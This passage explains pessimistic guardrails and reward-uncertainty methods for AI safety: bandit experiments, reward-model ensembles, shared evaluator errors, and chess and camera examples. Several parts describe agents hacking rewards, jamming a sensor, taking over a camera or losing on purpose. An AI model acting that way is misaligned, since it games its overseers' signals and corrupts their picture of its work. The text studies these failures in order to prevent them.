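Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machine arms with unknown payoffs. There were ten arms, and any reward above a certain limit blew up the machine and ended the game. The arms that gave the high rewards the agent sought were therefore also the dangerous ones. Each game lasted up to 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

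With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agent seldom blew up the machine but earned very little. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over all the theories, and was sometimes worse on both reward and deaths. The experiment confirms that α controls the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but doesn't show that the cautious estimate gives a better trade-off than averaging.

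The method requires the true theory to have a nonzero prior probability. Bengio and colleagues note that if it doesn't, the agent's beliefs would, in the independent case, settle on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory could predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster, and the bound would then understate the risk. The bound can also keep overstating the risk, because some simple theories that fit all the data may predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour.

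### Reward uncertainty in language models

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A response can get a high score because it is good or because of an error in the reward model.

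One precaution is to train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models, and be suspicious of responses on which they disagree. Suppose three models score four-paragraph answers from 0 to 1:

| Response | Scores | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Training on the average would favour A, while training on the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement would favour B. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds this uncertainty into training, estimating it with either an ensemble or a prompted language model.

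*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the worst-case rule to a training method that has no separate reward model. It trains several language models on people's preferences, infers a reward function from each, and uses the lowest of these rewards to define the final policy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores. It shows that averaging over the uncertainty and preparing for an unfavourable distribution both lead to a formula for one adjusted reward, which developers can use in the usual training procedure.

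The results so far are mixed. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduced an agent's reward when an ensemble disagreed about the value of its actions or when human annotators disagreed with one another. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used decision problems and simulated physical control tasks, so they are weak evidence about language models. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tested reasoning models, using three small reward models as an ensemble. It found that one form of caution, training a model on fixed data to stay close to its original behaviour, could increase reward hacking once the model began learning from new responses. Developers usually assume that this caution makes later training safer.

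#### Errors that every reward model shares

A further response, C, has a true quality of 0.2, but all three models score it at about 0.95 because they all overrate confident answers. Every version of the ensemble ranks it first, because it has the highest average and the highest minimum score, and there is almost no disagreement to penalise.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that one can't detect an error shared by every model in an ensemble from the scores alone. Suppose each score is the sum of the response's true quality and the model's error. Adding any amount h to the quality and subtracting h from every error leaves all the scores unchanged. Determining which version is right requires something outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

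Adding more models helps little when their errors are correlated. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their average score has a variance of σ² divided by

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ).

This is the effective number of independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than 2.

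Choosing the best of many responses makes the remaining error more harmful, because the search favours responses that the ensemble overrates. If the errors follow a bell curve and a response is the highest-scoring of K, its score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2 · v · log K)

on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error, the logarithm is natural, and the models have no error that is constant across responses to the same prompt. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5 and K = 100, the limit is about 2.25σ, compared with 0.96σ if their errors were uncorrelated. With 10,000 responses it rises to about 3.2σ. These are upper limits, so actual errors may be smaller.

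According to Afrin and Shihab, experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues showed that ensembles often reduce this problem, especially if their members already differ before developers fine-tune them as reward models. In the same experiments, some errors remained because every member made them.

A single stronger judge used to check the ensemble may make random errors, which look exactly like an error that the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two judges whose errors are independent, preferably judges of different kinds, such as an exact test and a separate model. Like the earlier advice to cross-check rewards from different states, this fails if both checks make the same mistake.

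### Combining caution with the consistency constraint

The consistency-preserving (CP) constraint stops the agent from exploiting its own evidence but doesn't make it careful. At C(u₁) = 0.4, losing with a working sensor satisfies the constraint and has an expected utility of 0.2, so the constrained agent loses on purpose.

Whether a worst-case rule prevents this depends on when the agent applies it. Suppose the agent applies the rule only to the candidates that will remain after it observes the reward. On the lost board, a reward of −1 or 1 leaves just one candidate, so the rule does not make the agent more cautious.

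| Plan | CP? | Worst case over present candidates | Worst case over remaining candidates, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral board, working sensor | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Lost board, working sensor | Yes | −1 | 0.2 |
| Lost board, sensor jammed at 1 | No | −1 | 1 |

An agent that used the last column without the constraint would lose and jam its sensor, like the unconstrained value learner. The constraint would stop it from jamming the sensor, but it would still lose. The agent chooses the neutral board only if it judges actions by their worst case over its current candidate reward functions.

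Cohen and Hutter argue that pessimism may also discourage tampering. Suppose their agent can't tell whether its reward is whatever a camera records or how satisfied its operators are. Taking over the camera might be worth 1 in the first case but only 0.1 in the second, while honest work is worth 0.5 in both. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously will work honestly instead of tampering to find out which is right. They present this argument as motivation for their design and don't claim to have proved it.

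An accident could remove this protection. If a fault makes the camera record a high reward while the operators are unhappy, the agent will have evidence against the theory that made it cautious. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for records of harm. The theory that harm has occurred and the theory that someone has recorded harm make the same predictions until the recording system fails, and then the data favour the theory about records. A guardrail that keeps both theories can help prevent the first case of tampering, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, but it may not prevent the next case.

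Similarly, if a loose wire leads the chess agent to rule out u₁, the worst-case rule has only u₂ left to consider.

Designers could use both rules, first excluding plans that fail the CP test and then choosing the plan with the best worst case under the agent's present beliefs. In the chess example, the agent would avoid losing no matter which candidate it considered more likely. But it might not keep its sensor working, because the neutral board has the same worst-case value when the sensor is stuck at 0.
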